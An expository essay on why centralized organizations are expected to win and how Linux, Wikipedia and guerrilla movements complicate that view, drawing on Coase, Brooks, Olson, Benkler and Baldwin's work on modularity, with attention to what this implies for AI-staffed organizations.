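# Open-source software, peer production and insurgencies as counterexamples to centralized organizational advantage

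## Why unified organizations are expected to win

Loosely connected people have sometimes matched or beaten a richer opponent with a single chain of command. The usual examples are Linux, an operating system that began as a student's hobby; Wikipedia, an encyclopedia written by volunteers; and several guerrilla movements, including those that outlasted the United States in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Economists, lawyers and military historians have argued over these cases for decades because, according to several well-supported theories, the winner should have been the hierarchy, an organization in which a recognized authority assigns work and settles disputes.

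The old argument that unified organizations win is now being applied to AI. Suppose a million people each have a capable AI assistant, while one organization directs thousands of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little step-by-step supervision). Would the organization win, whatever the two sides were competing over? People who hope it need not win tend to cite Linux. The obvious reply is that Linux beat companies staffed by people, who quit, get bored, misunderstand each other and need managing, and that thousands of copies of one model may have fewer of these problems. Judging that reply requires knowing why the dispersed side won and, before that, why anyone expected it to lose.

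### Coase and the cost of using a market

Economists in the 1930s often described the economy as a system that runs itself, with labour and materials moving in response to prices. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that this description fails inside a firm, where a workman moves from department Y to department X because he is ordered to, not because relative prices have changed. Coase asked why anyone needs a boss if prices coordinate people so well.

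Coase's answer was that using prices has a cost. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. This is hardest when the buyer wants a service over a long period and can't yet foresee the details. An employment contract replaces a long series of exact contracts with a single loose one. The worker agrees to obey directions within limits in return for certain pay, and the employer decides later what the directions will be.

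Coase also asked why, then, one big firm doesn't produce everything. He suggested that past some size, each extra transaction costs more to organize, and the person in charge starts putting people and materials in the wrong places. So a firm grows until organizing one more transaction costs it as much as the same exchange would cost on the market or inside another firm. Coase expected the costs of organizing to rise with the distance between the transactions, their variety, and the likelihood that prices will change.

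Coase argues that the telephone and the telegraph tend to make firms larger because they reduce the cost of organizing at a distance. He adds in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of management and the cost of using markets, so firms will shrink if the telephone reduces market costs by more. AI could also reduce both costs. Agents that all read the same files would make management cheaper, while assistants that find partners, draft agreements and check deliveries would make it cheaper for strangers to deal with each other. Coase's theory is a good explanation of why bosses exist, but it leaves open whether cheap AI favours firms or markets.

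Coase's theory also leaves out volunteers. It compares firms with markets, but the people who write Linux or Wikipedia mostly answer to neither. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, the legal scholar Yochai Benkler (2002) observed that programmers in free software projects do not generally take part because a boss told them to or because someone offered them a price, though some do. He called this arrangement peer production, in which people choose their own tasks on a shared product and are not directed mainly by managers or prices. Benkler kept Coase's method of comparing costs but added peer production as a third option, which can have the lowest costs when the work splits into small enough pieces. Peer production is therefore a puzzle for the two-way comparison of firms and markets, but not for Coase's reasoning about costs.

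### Brooks's law and the arithmetic of communication

Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, a large IBM operating system, and came away doubting that more people means faster work. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) distinguishes jobs by how well they can be divided. Twice as many workers can reap a field of wheat in half the time, but bearing a child takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Software falls in between, because people can work on separate parts but then have to communicate. Each new worker needs training, so the total training effort grows in proportion to the number of workers. If each part must be coordinated separately with every other part, communication effort grows as n(n−1)/2, the number of pairs among n people.

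"Oversimplifying outrageously", as he put it, Brooks stated a law that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later. In his example, three people have four months to do twelve person-months of work, but the first month's portion takes two months. Nine person-months remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the three experienced workers spends the third month training them, which leaves two people making progress. At the end of that month at least seven person-months remain, and the five people have one month left. They also have to divide up the work again and do extra testing, so the product is as late as if nobody had joined.

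Ten people form 45 pairs, but connecting each of them to a central coordinator takes only ten links. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs but need only 1,000 links to a coordinator. No one can coordinate a thousand people directly, so real organizations add layers. With one supervisor for every ten people, a thousand workers need 100 supervisors, ten managers above them and one person at the top. This takes 1,110 links, which is still about 450 times fewer than the number of pairs.

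If each programmer adds 100 units of work a month and each pair uses up one unit in talk, ten programmers produce 955 units, close to the 1,000 they would produce without that loss. A hundred produce 5,050, about half of the 10,000 they would otherwise produce. At 201, output falls to zero. Taken at face value, this model implies that a project with thousands of scattered contributors would produce nothing.

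Brooks's own statement is conditional, though, because the number of pairs matters only if each part must be coordinated with every other part. The *Jargon File*, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives the same arithmetic in its entry *Brooks's Law* and adds that it is "not the whole story".

Two further points weaken the arithmetic as an argument for command. OS/360 was itself a hierarchical project, so Brooks's law describes a problem that hierarchies have too. A hub also need not be a boss, since ten people who all read and edit one shared page have ten links, just as ten people reporting to one boss do. The arithmetic supports having a common centre through which information passes, whether or not that centre gives orders. It also does not address Friedrich Hayek's worry that much of what people on the spot know never reaches a centre.

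### Olson and the free rider

Coase and Brooks wrote about the cost of coordinating people who already intend to do the work. The economist Mancur Olson asked why people would contribute in the first place. In *collective action*, Olson (2008) explained that when a tariff on imports raises the price of a crop, every farmer who grows it gains, including those who paid no dues to the organization that lobbied for the tariff. Because one farmer's dues are very unlikely to decide the outcome, a rational, self-interested farmer takes the higher price without paying, which economists call free-riding. The same argument applies to any good that non-payers can't be kept from enjoying.

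Large groups find it harder to organize because each member gains less from the result. Suppose a tariff is worth $10 million in total and costs $500,000 to lobby for. If ten identical growers share the benefit, each gets $1 million, so any one of them would pay the whole cost alone. If a million growers share it, each gets $10, and none of them lobbies. Olson argued that a group can organize if it is small or has "selective incentives", which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a person contributed. Labour unions, for instance, often made membership a condition of employment. As evidence that large groups struggle to organize, he noted that consumers and the unemployed are hardly organized anywhere, despite their many common interests.

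A hierarchy has selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or penalize those who don't. A firm stops paying people who stop working, and an army punishes deserters. A million volunteers have no such incentives, so more of them are expected to leave the work to others. The problem is expected to be worse for an insurgency (an armed campaign by a non-state group against a government or occupier), because a fighter risks death for a new government that a neighbour who stayed home would also live under.

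This is probably the most serious of the theoretical objections, but it doesn't always apply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, a much smaller subgroup may gain enough from the good to provide it alone, while everyone else rides free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The arrangement may cause resentment over a tariff, but it is nearly harmless with software, because copying a program costs almost nothing and the free riders take nothing away from the people who wrote it. Linux therefore needed only a few thousand people, or their employers, to want it badly enough to contribute. Olson also allowed that social pressure can hold a large group together if it is a federation of many small ones, which is at least a plausible description of a guerrilla movement made up of village bands.

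### The three cases

Linux is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which shares out a computer's processor, memory and devices among programs. On 25 August 1991 Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, told an online discussion group that he was writing a free operating system. His message, *What would you like to see most in minix?* (1991), described it as "just a hobby, won't be big and professional like gnu". GNU was the free software project that Richard Stallman had started in 1984, and its components together with Torvalds's kernel make up the full system. Linux competed with Microsoft and the companies that sold commercial versions of Unix. It now runs most web servers and, inside Android, most smartphones. Version 7.3 came out on 18 October 2026 with 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of them first-time contributors, according to *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and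 delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). If each of those developers had to coordinate with every other, they would form more than 4.5 million pairs. Some developers already use AI. Jakub Kicinski, who looks after the networking code, guessed that a third to a half of one batch of 648 changes came from AI-driven tidying, and called his team "completely overwhelmed".

Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started Wikipedia in January 2001 as a side project to Nupedia, an online encyclopedia whose expert-written articles went through a long review. Wikipedia let anyone edit any page and paid nobody to write. Its established rivals were *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which had a paid editorial staff and a reputation built over more than two centuries, and Microsoft's *Encarta*. Microsoft closed *Encarta* in 2009, and Britannica announced the end of its printed edition in 2012. The English Wikipedia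 has more than seven million articles.

The guerrilla victories are a more varied group. In Algeria, the National Liberation Front fought France from 1954 until France conceded independence in 1962. In Vietnam, southern guerrillas and the North Vietnamese army fought until the United States withdrew its troops in 1973, and the North took Saigon two years later. In Afghanistan, the United States and its allies drove the Taliban from power in 2001 and fought them for twenty years, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. In all three wars, the losing side had regular armies with a formal chain of command, far more money, and better weapons.

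### What a real counterexample needs

Readers can easily give these stories too much or too little weight. A case counts against the expected advantage of hierarchy only if it meets four conditions.

The two sides have to be competing with each other. Linux competed directly with commercial Unix and Windows on servers. It also competed on desktop computers, where it mostly lost, so anyone who counts the servers has to count the desktops too.

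A volunteer project is a counterexample only if its product is comparable to what a hierarchy makes, not just good for volunteer work. The web server program Apache easily meets this standard. Its developers beat Microsoft, though Benkler (2017) wrote in *Peer production, the commons, and the future of the firm* that any economist who had predicted this in 1996 "would have been laughed out of the room".

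A counterexample needs a dispersed winner, meaning many people or small groups without a common command, and the cases are weakest on this condition. Torvalds makes the final decision about what enters the Linux kernel, and companies such as Intel and Google pay many of the people who write it. The legal scholar David McGowan used the kernel to argue that projects outside the market need hierarchical control. Benkler disagreed with much of this but granted that projects sometimes use a hierarchy to combine contributions. In Vietnam, the army that took Saigon was under the command of generals.

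Finally, a case is a counterexample only if dispersion helped cause the win. Wikipedia was free to read and *Britannica* mostly was not, so a free encyclopedia with a paid staff might have won too. The best test is to compare the project with a more unified version of itself. Such comparisons are rare, but Nupedia comes close. It had the same founders and financial backer as Wikipedia and was also free, but its experts finished only about two dozen articles. That is evidence against slow expert review by volunteers, but it doesn't show what a large paid staff with Wikipedia's budget could have done. For the insurgents, the rival explanations include foreign sponsors, difficult terrain and the foreign army's ability to go home.

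### Three kinds of contest

Another reason for caution is that the cases differ in what winning means. Linux, Apache and Wikipedia won by producing a better good, which users chose over the alternatives. In this kind of competition, an opponent's resources matter only through what it builds with them, and nobody has to be defeated, since Windows and Linux can both go on existing.

*Surviving* requires much less, since the weaker side wins as long as the stronger one fails to destroy it. A rival can't end an open-source project by buying or bankrupting a company, because anyone may copy the code and continue developing it separately (such a copy is called a fork). A guerrilla band also wins in this sense if it still exists after the army has swept its valley, even if it has achieved nothing else.

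Whether the opponent gives up depends at least as much on its own losses and patience as on anything the weaker side does. French troops broke the National Liberation Front's network in the city of Algiers in 1957, and France still left Algeria five years later. Survival helped the Front achieve this but was not enough on its own, since many insurgents have survived for decades without making their opponent leave.

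Arguments about AI often use evidence from one of these contests to draw conclusions about another. The war in Afghanistan, for example, was a contest of patience, so it is poor evidence that people with assistants could build better software than an AI-staffed organization (one under a single direction whose work is done mostly by agents). Coase and Brooks were explaining how people produce things, and their theories are little help in predicting when a government will tire of a war. Olson's argument applies to all three contests, since somebody has to write the code, hide the fighters or keep up the pressure while others wait for the benefit. AI might change the opponent most in the contest of patience. France and the United States had conscripts, casualties and voters. An organization that sends agents has fewer people to lose, though it still has bills to pay and owners or citizens who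 may decide that the fight isn't worth it.

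## Splitting the work into small, separable tasks

Brooks's count of communication pairs applies only where every part has to be coordinated with every other part. Benkler's explanation of Linux and Wikipedia starts from work where someone can finish a useful piece before consulting anybody. In his account, what unpaid, unmanaged people can make depends on how far the work divides into independent pieces, how small the pieces are, and how easily someone can check and combine them, rather than on the project's total cost or complexity.

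### Letting people choose their own tasks

Assigning work through prices or managers' instructions requires describing the worker and the job precisely. Benkler thought such descriptions work well enough for pulling a lever all day but badly for creative work, because people differ a lot in talent, experience and interests, and the same person works better on some days than on others. Much of this information never reaches managers or gets written into contracts. People who pick their own tasks can use what they know about themselves without explaining it to anyone.

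Free choice also lets more people work on more material. Benkler imagines two firms. The best person to work on some of the first firm's material works for the second firm, and she would do the job better than anyone at the first firm by some amount m. If hiring her or licensing the material costs more than m, the second-best person does the job. If the material is open to everyone, she can do the job without being hired or getting a license.

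Benkler also counts the possible combinations of people and files. If two people work in separate firms, each with one file, there are two combinations. If both people can use both files, there are nine, because either person or both together can use either file or both. Most such combinations are worthless, and Benkler declines to turn the count into a general law. He argues that a larger pool of people is more likely to contain someone unusually well suited to the job.

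Benkler names several weak spots in the argument. People misjudge their own abilities, so every successful project needs some way to weed out bad work. A larger pool of contributors also contains more incompetent and malicious people, and more people who unknowingly duplicate each other's work. He concedes that pay and supervision may work better where a job calls for steady, fairly standard effort.

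His argument also depends on workers being hard to compare. Peer production's advantage over a firm would shrink if the firm's workers were copies of one AI model, since a manager who has tested one copy knows roughly what the others can do.

### Modularity, granularity and integration

Modularity is the degree to which people can split a product into parts and change one part without changing the others. It lets contributors work at different times without waiting for each other. Granularity is the size of the smallest useful contribution, measured in time and effort. Integration is the work of checking contributions and combining them into one working product. Benkler argues that peer production needs modular work, mostly small pieces, and easy integration.

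His clearest example is Clickworkers, a NASA project that asked the public to mark craters on maps of Mars, a job that would otherwise take a scientist or graduate student months. Each marking took a few minutes at most. In its first six months, the site had more than 85,000 visitors and recorded 1.9 million entries. An early study suggested that people who came only once did 37% of the work. Several people marked each crater, and a program averaged the results, which NASA found to be virtually indistinguishable from the markings of an experienced geologist. Analysts did have to remove the work of an art student who had drawn concentric circles for a class assignment. One software engineer ran the project part-time.

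Clickworkers is better evidence about small tasks than about working without a hierarchy, because NASA's staff chose and divided the work and the volunteers decided only how much of it to do.

Novels are among the hardest works to divide because each chapter depends on everything before it, and Benkler expected them to be difficult to peer-produce. The most successful attempt he knew of, a website called The Company Therapist, produced a mosaic of stories instead of a conventional novel. Contributors added patients' interview notes or the therapist's comments to a shared set of files. Most other collaborative fiction felt disjointed to people who expected a novel.

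Work on Linux and Wikipedia divides into small, separate tasks, more like marking craters than writing a novel. Much of the Linux kernel consists of drivers, the pieces of code that operate particular devices, and someone can write a driver for one printer port without touching the driver for another. Someone who notices a wrong date in a Wikipedia article can fix it in a minute.

A task can be too small to be useful. A contribution has to be worth more than the effort of checking it, so a project that keeps splitting its work into smaller tasks eventually overwhelms its reviewers, whose problems the next section covers. Benkler also thought a mix of task sizes works best, because it gives highly motivated contributors something substantial to do while still including people who have only five minutes.

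### Why weak motives can be enough

Suppose a program takes 30,000 hours to write. If 30 people write it, each has to work 1,000 hours, about half a working year, and few people will do that unpaid. If 30,000 people write it, each works one hour, and almost any motive is enough for that, including boredom. Benkler concludes that with enough contributors, the money needed to attract each contribution becomes trivial.

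Benkler divides a person's reward for doing something into money, the pleasure of doing it, and its social meaning. Money doesn't always add to the other two. He points out that a dinner guest who gets out a checkbook at the end of the meal probably won't be invited back. For someone who has finished the day's paid work and wants company or respect, a small payment might make a task less attractive.

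Some jobs are also too small to pay for. Let V be the value of a contribution, Cm the cost of arranging a payment for it, and Csp the cost of giving the contributor some recognition or sense of purpose. When Cm > V > Csp, the job is worth doing but not worth paying for. If correcting a spelling mistake is worth 50 cents to readers, and finding, hiring and paying someone to do it costs $5, no firm will buy the correction. A site with an "edit" button will still get it if the button and the community around it cost less than 50 cents per correction. More tasks fall into this range as they get smaller.

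This partly answers Olson's worry about large groups. Olson was right that a bigger group usually contains a larger *share* of free riders, but a software project needs a certain *number* of contributors. If one user in a thousand contributes, growth from one million users to ten million brings 9,000 more contributors. It also brings nearly nine million more free riders, but their use of the software doesn't reduce anyone else's. Benkler adds that free riders can help, because a programmer who writes code to build a reputation or sell consulting services gains when more people use the program.

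### Several attempts at each part

Splitting a product into modules also lets people try several new versions of one module and keep the best without changing the rest of the product. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) treats this as an option in the financial sense, meaning a right to swap in a new version without any obligation to do so. A bad version wastes the effort of making it, but nobody has to use it.

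Their value for one module, after costs, is

σ√n · Q(k) − C·k − Z

where

- σ is the module's technical potential, or how widely the results of redesigning it might vary per task;
- n is the number of tasks in the module, so that σ√n is the spread of results for the module as a whole;
- k is the number of separate attempts;
- Q(k) is the expected result of the best of k attempts, in units of that spread, counting the existing design as zero;
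- C is the cost of one attempt;
- Z is the cost of changing the other modules that depend on this one, which Clark and Baldwin call its visibility.

The square root appears because good and bad luck on separate tasks partly cancel out. If results follow a bell curve centred on the existing design, Q(1) is about 0.40, and each further attempt raises Q by less. For example, a module might have a spread of $100,000, cost $20,000 per attempt, and have nothing else depending on it.

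| Attempts | Q(k) | Expected gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | $39,900 | $20,000 | $19,900 |
| 2 | 0.68 | $68,100 | $40,000 | $28,100 |
| 3 | 0.89 | $88,800 | $60,000 | $28,800 |
| 4 | 1.05 | $104,600 | $80,000 | $24,600 |

Three attempts are best. But if every change to this module required $30,000 of rework in other modules, even three attempts would lose money, and the old design would stay.

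Now suppose a product has four such parts. If they can only be replaced together, a new version costs $80,000. The spread for the whole product is $200,000, twice that of a single part, so one attempt has an expected gain of about $79,800, slightly less than its cost. If the parts are separate modules, three attempts at each give a total expected net gain of about $115,000, before subtracting the cost of making the design modular. Separate modules are worth more because a good new part can be kept even if another new part is bad.

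According to *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, the arithmetic applies only when the outcome is uncertain in advance, people can rank the results and act on the ranking, and one person's use of the result doesn't exclude anyone else's. Software usually qualifies, since programs can be ranked by measures such as speed. Two drafts of a constitution are much harder to rank, and a rebel group can't run three versions of the same ambush and keep the best one.

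A firm pays for every failed attempt, but contributors to an open project pay for their own, so the project can afford more attempts than a firm with the same budget. Anything that makes attempts cheaper, including AI, raises the best number of attempts for both. If the cost per attempt falls to $5,000, the best number for this module rises from three to ten.

### Less free-riding in a modular project

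Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *The Architecture of Participation*, applied the same ideas to Olson's problem. They showed mathematically that a codebase with more modularity or more option value gives developers more reason to join and stay, and has less free-riding in equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. This is because such a codebase gives developers something to trade.

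Suppose two programmers each want a program that is worth 20 units to them and takes 12 units of effort to write. If it has to be written as a single block, whoever writes it comes out 8 ahead and the other gets 20 without working, so each would rather wait and at most one of them works. If the program splits into halves, each worth 10 and taking 6 units of effort, and each programmer writes one, both come out 14 ahead. Neither gains by stopping, because a programmer who writes nothing while the other writes one half gets only 10. One of them may still end up writing both halves while the other waits, but splitting the program makes a fair exchange possible, and the exchange can continue without a contract.

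Option value has a similar effect on people who arrive late. In the table above, a second attempt at the module raises the expected gain by about $28,000 and costs $20,000, so a programmer who will use the module herself has a reason to write a version even though somebody else already has. If the result were certain, she would copy the existing version.

All of this concerns people who want to use what they write. That motive doesn't lead anyone to write a manual for beginners, which may be part of why open projects have often been better at web servers than at software for people who can't program.

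### Linux and Mozilla

Code is unusually easy to measure, so researchers can test whether open projects produce more modular designs. In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006) compared Linux with Mozilla, the web browser whose code Netscape had written in-house and opened to the public in 1998. They used a dependency matrix, a grid that lists every source file down the side and across the top, with a mark wherever one file uses something in another.

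Direct links understate how far a change can spread. If file A uses B and B uses C, a change to C may break A as well. The researchers traced the indirect links too and calculated the propagation cost, the share of cells in the grid that are filled once every chain has been followed. It gives the average share of the system that a change to one file could affect. Suppose a system has four files, where A uses B, B uses C, and D has no links. Counting each file as dependent on itself, A depends on three files, B on two, and C and D on one each. That fills seven of the 16 cells, a propagation cost of 44%. Removing the link between A and B lowers it to 31%.

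The first public version of Mozilla and a Linux kernel of about the same size each had roughly 1,700 source files. Propagation cost, the share of files that a change to a typical file could reach, was about 17% in Mozilla (some 290 files) and about 5% in Linux (fewer than 90). This difference seems to strongly support the idea that scattered volunteers produce modular code and firms produce tangled code.

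But the study also found that after Mozilla's developers redesigned the code in 1998 to make it more modular, its propagation cost fell to under 3%, lower than that of a comparable version of Linux. This deliberate decision by the people in charge changed the design far more than the difference between Netscape and Linux would lead one to expect. The comparison between Netscape and Linux is also flawed because a browser and a kernel do different jobs. Kernels contain many largely unrelated drivers, which would make them look modular whoever wrote them.

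### Conway's law

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, dealt with that flaw by comparing products that do the same job, one from an open project and one from a commercial firm. They were testing Conway's law, the programmer Melvin Conway's 1968 idea that the design of a system copies the communication structure of the organization that designs it. Two programmers who share an office can let their parts depend on each other in many informal ways, because they can easily talk through any problems, but two who have never met will want a small, clearly defined connection.

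In every pair, the open project's product was more modular. The largest difference in how far a change could spread was a factor of eight. This is much better evidence than a comparison of one kernel with one browser, but it doesn't settle which causes which. Loose organization may lead to modular code, as Conway thought. Projects with tangled code may also fail early because they never attract outsiders, so researchers looking at well-known open projects see only the modular ones. Both possibilities are equally informative about what a dispersed group needs in order to succeed.

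A broader review, *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016), found more mixed results across 142 studies of whether ties between people match the dependencies in their work. If Bob's task depends on Alice's, and Carol's depends on neither, the hypothesis predicts that Alice and Bob will talk regularly, sit near each other or work for the same employer, and that Carol needn't do any of these with them. Among studies that described firms and industries, 70% strongly supported the hypothesis, 22% partly supported it and 8% didn't support it. Among studies that described open collaborative projects, 56% didn't support it.

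This is compatible with the finding about matched products, because open projects can have more modular code overall and still contain many places where Bob's work depends on Alice's. Colfer and Baldwin found that strangers often manage these dependencies without the usual ties, and they credit digital technology with enabling new ways to coordinate. *Design Rules Volume 2*, Baldwin's later work on open source, emphasizes what she calls radical transparency, meaning that nobody can stop anyone from viewing, copying, changing or redistributing the code. Bob doesn't need to know Alice if he can read all her code and see recent changes.

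Benkler's modularity condition is probably too strict if it means that contributors must never depend on each other. They can depend on each other somewhat, as long as they can all see the same up-to-date work.

Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way to save scarce attention, because people can't keep track of a whole complicated system and so talk mainly to those whose work touches theirs. AI agents that can read a large codebase in minutes may have less need of this, and an organization made of them might manage entangled designs that a human firm could not. This is a guess, since none of the 142 studies covered such an organization.

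### What contributors want

In the early 2000s, the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole thought altruism explained little about why people contribute to open source, since many beneficiaries were rich companies and altruism hadn't built other industries. They argued that programmers contribute to fix bugs that annoy them in software they use and to show their skill to future employers and peers. Open code makes it easy to show skill because anyone can see who wrote what. Benkler considered theirs the best overall account of the motives involved, but noted that the reputation motive fit poorly with two successful projects. Apache and the Free Software Foundation both did very well, though neither published the names of individual contributors at the time.

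Eric von Hippel and Georg von Krogh, who study innovation, gave a related answer in 2003. People who write code learn from it, often enjoy it, and end up with a program that fits their own needs exactly. People who only download the program miss the learning and enjoyment, and it fits their needs less closely. Contributors therefore keep private benefits even when they give the code away, but Olson's calculation includes only the shared good.

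Surveys of open-source developers mostly agree that their motives are mixed. In the early 2000s, Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf surveyed 684 developers from 287 projects. How creative developers felt while working on a project was the strongest predictor of how much time they spent on it. About 40% were paid to take part. In a 2021 paper, Marco Gerosa and colleagues surveyed 242 contributors and found that learning and intellectual stimulation still mattered a lot, while reputation and social motives had become more common. These surveys reach people who are still contributing and willing to respond, so they provide little evidence about why others left.

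### When companies write most of the code

Torvalds once called the Linux kernel a hobby, but many of its developers are now paid. The Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports its development, reported in 2017 that only about 8% of changes came from developers it knew to be unpaid, down from nearly 15% in its 2012 report. It traced most of the rest to employers such as chipmakers, cloud providers and companies that sell support for Linux.

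Companies have straightforward reasons to fund open-source software. *Open Sourcing as a Profit-Maximizing Strategy for Downstream Firms* describes how companies that buy a component from a supplier can jointly build a free substitute for it. They let other companies use it without contributing, partly because excluding them would be expensive and partly because including them brings benefits. Without a free substitute, a company that sells servers would have to pay Microsoft or a Unix vendor for an operating system. Olson allowed for this situation, in which a few members of a group want something enough to provide it themselves. By 2002, when Benkler wrote, IBM had committed a billion dollars to supporting Linux and Apache.

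Whether a product written largely by company staff still counts as a counterexample to the advantage of unified organizations depends on which part of the advantage one has in mind. Linux today is poor evidence that weakly motivated volunteers working in their spare time can outproduce paid staff, because most of its developers are paid. It is also weaker evidence for the benefits of choosing one's own task, since an engineer at Intel may be working on a driver because a manager asked for it. Of the features that *Design Rules Volume 2* lists for open source (distributed governance, scattered contributors, voluntary participation and choice of tasks, and radical transparency), voluntary participation and choice of tasks have weakened most.

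But the companies are rivals, and none of them runs the project. Intel and Google can order their employees to write patches, but they can't order the kernel's maintainers to accept them. No single budget or strategy covers the work of the 3,021 developers behind the latest version. Coase would have expected one firm to absorb a job of this size if coordinating it through separate firms cost too much, and that hasn't happened in 35 years. For the AI question, Linux supports the claim that many organizations without a common command can build something better than one organization can. It gives much less support to the claim that a million individuals with assistants could.

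Volunteers had already made Linux good enough for IBM to invest in, so the companies joined a project that was already succeeding. But Linux came to dominate servers and phones with their help, and we can't know whether it would have done so without them. Wikipedia is the stronger case on motives, since it still pays nobody to write its articles.

### Work that won't split, and hierarchies that can split it too

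Some products are better when designed as a whole. According to *Modularity and Innovation* (2004), product designers are usually advised to choose a modular structure when flexibility and fast innovation matter more than overall performance, and an integrated structure when performance comes first. Standard connections between parts add size, weight or delay that an integrated design can avoid. Dispersed groups will therefore probably do worse where the last few percent of performance decides the outcome, as in racing cars. Training a large AI model in one run is arguably another such job, because the computation is tightly coupled and no volunteer can usefully contribute a spare hour to it.

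A task that looks indivisible may also become divisible once somebody has designed the connections between its parts. That design work is itself hard to split, and usually a few people do it. In *Of Hackers and Hairdressers*, Langlois and Garzarelli (2008) found that open-source projects are hybrids that combine voluntary work with some planning. The hairdressers in the title worked on an entirely planned project, an enormous set of mathematical tables that the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce in the 1790s. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into instructions, and several dozen other people only added and subtracted. Many of these were hairdressers who had lost their aristocratic clients in the Revolution. Their tasks were as small and separable as those on Wikipedia, but Prony directed the whole project.

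Firms have done the same with products. In the 1960s IBM's engineers fixed the connections between hardware, software and peripherals for the System/360 line, so that customers could move to a larger machine without rewriting their programs. The Innovation Show, a podcast that interviewed Baldwin and Clark, presents this as the first deliberate modular platform strategy. IBM had separated the parts of its product, but the programmers writing its operating system, OS/360, still got in each other's way, and Brooks's law came from that project. Two decades later Sun Microsystems largely drove Apollo Computer out of the workstation market. Baldwin recalls that Sun's edge was being "more modular", the puzzle that started her research with Clark.

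Sun, Apollo and the IBM of System/360 were all hierarchies. A unified organization can therefore gain the option value of modular design by splitting its product, running several attempts at each part and keeping the best. Splitting the work makes dispersed production possible but doesn't by itself give it an advantage. Any advantage has to come from something the firm can't copy by redesigning its product, such as attempts by people it would never have thought to hire. The project also has to be able to check those attempts easily enough to use them.

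## Reviewing and merging what strangers contribute

Once thousands of strangers can contribute, someone has to decide which contributions to keep. The Linux kernel's maintainers, who can accept or refuse changes, check them before they go in. Wikipedia publishes edits immediately and relies on other people to remove bad ones. In both projects, some contributors can reject others' work, which looks a lot like what bosses do.

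### A patch on its way into Linux

Suppose an engineer notices that her Intel network card stops working when her laptop wakes from sleep, and writes a ten-line fix. The kernel's source code includes a file that lists who looks after each part, and a script uses it to find the people and mailing lists for the files she changed. She emails them a patch, a text file showing which lines to remove and add. Anyone on the public list can read it and object. If a reviewer asks for changes, she sends a second version, and many patches go through several.

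The maintainers of Intel's network drivers review the patch first and can reject it. If they accept it, they add it to their own copy of the kernel and pass it on to the networking maintainers, who can refuse any change to the networking code. Those maintainers then ask Torvalds to merge a batch of changes into the main copy. Only he can merge code there, and *Engineering Formality and Software Risk in Debian Python Packages* (2024) uses this as its example of a centralized project. He accepts new features only in the two weeks after each release, and mostly bug fixes for the next seven weeks or so.

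Torvalds can't read everything he merges, since version 7.3 averaged roughly 300 changes a day over a nine-week cycle. He mostly trusts the maintainers who send him batches of changes. They are unelected and get their authority from his trust, so a maintainer would have little left to decide if Torvalds stopped taking their batches.

Maintainers' authority also has limits. Early in 2025 Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the code that lets devices read and write memory directly, objected to new Rust code that used his. Torvalds answered that a maintainer can refuse changes to his own code but can't decide who uses it, and Hellwig gave up the post.

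### An edit on its way through Wikipedia

When a new editor corrects the founding date of a town on Wikipedia, readers see the change immediately. The first check is by ClueBot NG, a program that looks for edits that resemble past vandalism and undoes the most obvious ones. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) report in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* that by 2012 it was rejecting more than 40,000 edits a month, half of them within five seconds.

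After the bots, volunteers called patrollers look through recent changes. Some use tools such as Huggle, which lines up suspicious edits and lets the user undo, or "revert", each one with a click. On most pages anybody can revert anybody, so the new editor could revert the patroller, but Wikipedia's custom is for her to make her case on the article's talk page instead. There the two of them argue from published sources and written policies until enough people agree or somebody gives up.

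If Wikipedia editors start fighting over an article, an administrator can lock the page or block an account. Administrators are editors whom other editors have approved for the job. Their powers concern pages and behaviour, and they have no more say than other editors over what an article says. The worst disputes about behaviour go to the Arbitration Committee, a group of volunteers elected by editors. It can ban people and remove administrators' powers, but it doesn't rule on what articles should say.

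Nobody on Wikipedia, including its co-founder, therefore has the final say that Torvalds has. In November 2025 Jimmy Wales posted a statement arguing that the article "Gaza genocide" did not meet the site's neutrality standard, and he suggested different wording. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes how other editors told him to argue his position like everyone else, and one wrote that he "is just an editor".

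### The hidden-hierarchy objection

Even with formal equality like this, a small group can run things, and the sociologist Robert Michels argued a century ago that one nearly always does. His "iron law of oligarchy" holds that as a voluntary organization grows, a few early leaders take control and their interests drift away from the members'.

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested this on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, a company that Wales co-founded to host wikis on subjects such as video games and television shows. They had every edit from 2004 to April 2010, and looked for three signs of oligarchy as a wiki gained contributors:

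- Fewer new administrators. Each time the number of registered contributors rose by a factor of about 2.7, the odds of adding an administrator fell to 0.81 times what they had been. At that rate, a wiki with 800 contributors would have about a third lower odds than one with 100.
- More rule-making by administrators. With total activity on administrative pages held constant, 1% more accounts went with 3% more edits to those pages by administrators.
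- More rejection of experienced people. With the number of edits by experienced contributors held constant, 1% more accounts went with 5% more of their edits being reverted by administrators.

The first result is the hardest to dismiss, because a wiki can have any number of administrators and, as Shaw and Hill point out, adding one takes no resources. The third is weaker evidence of a ruling group. Shaw and Hill read these reverts as a sign that the leaders' interests had diverged from the members', but they may be partly because a nearly complete wiki has less room for additions. The wikis are also mostly fan sites, and the study doesn't show that Wikipedia or Linux developed the same way. Linux has less need of such a study, because Linus Torvalds has led the project since 1991.

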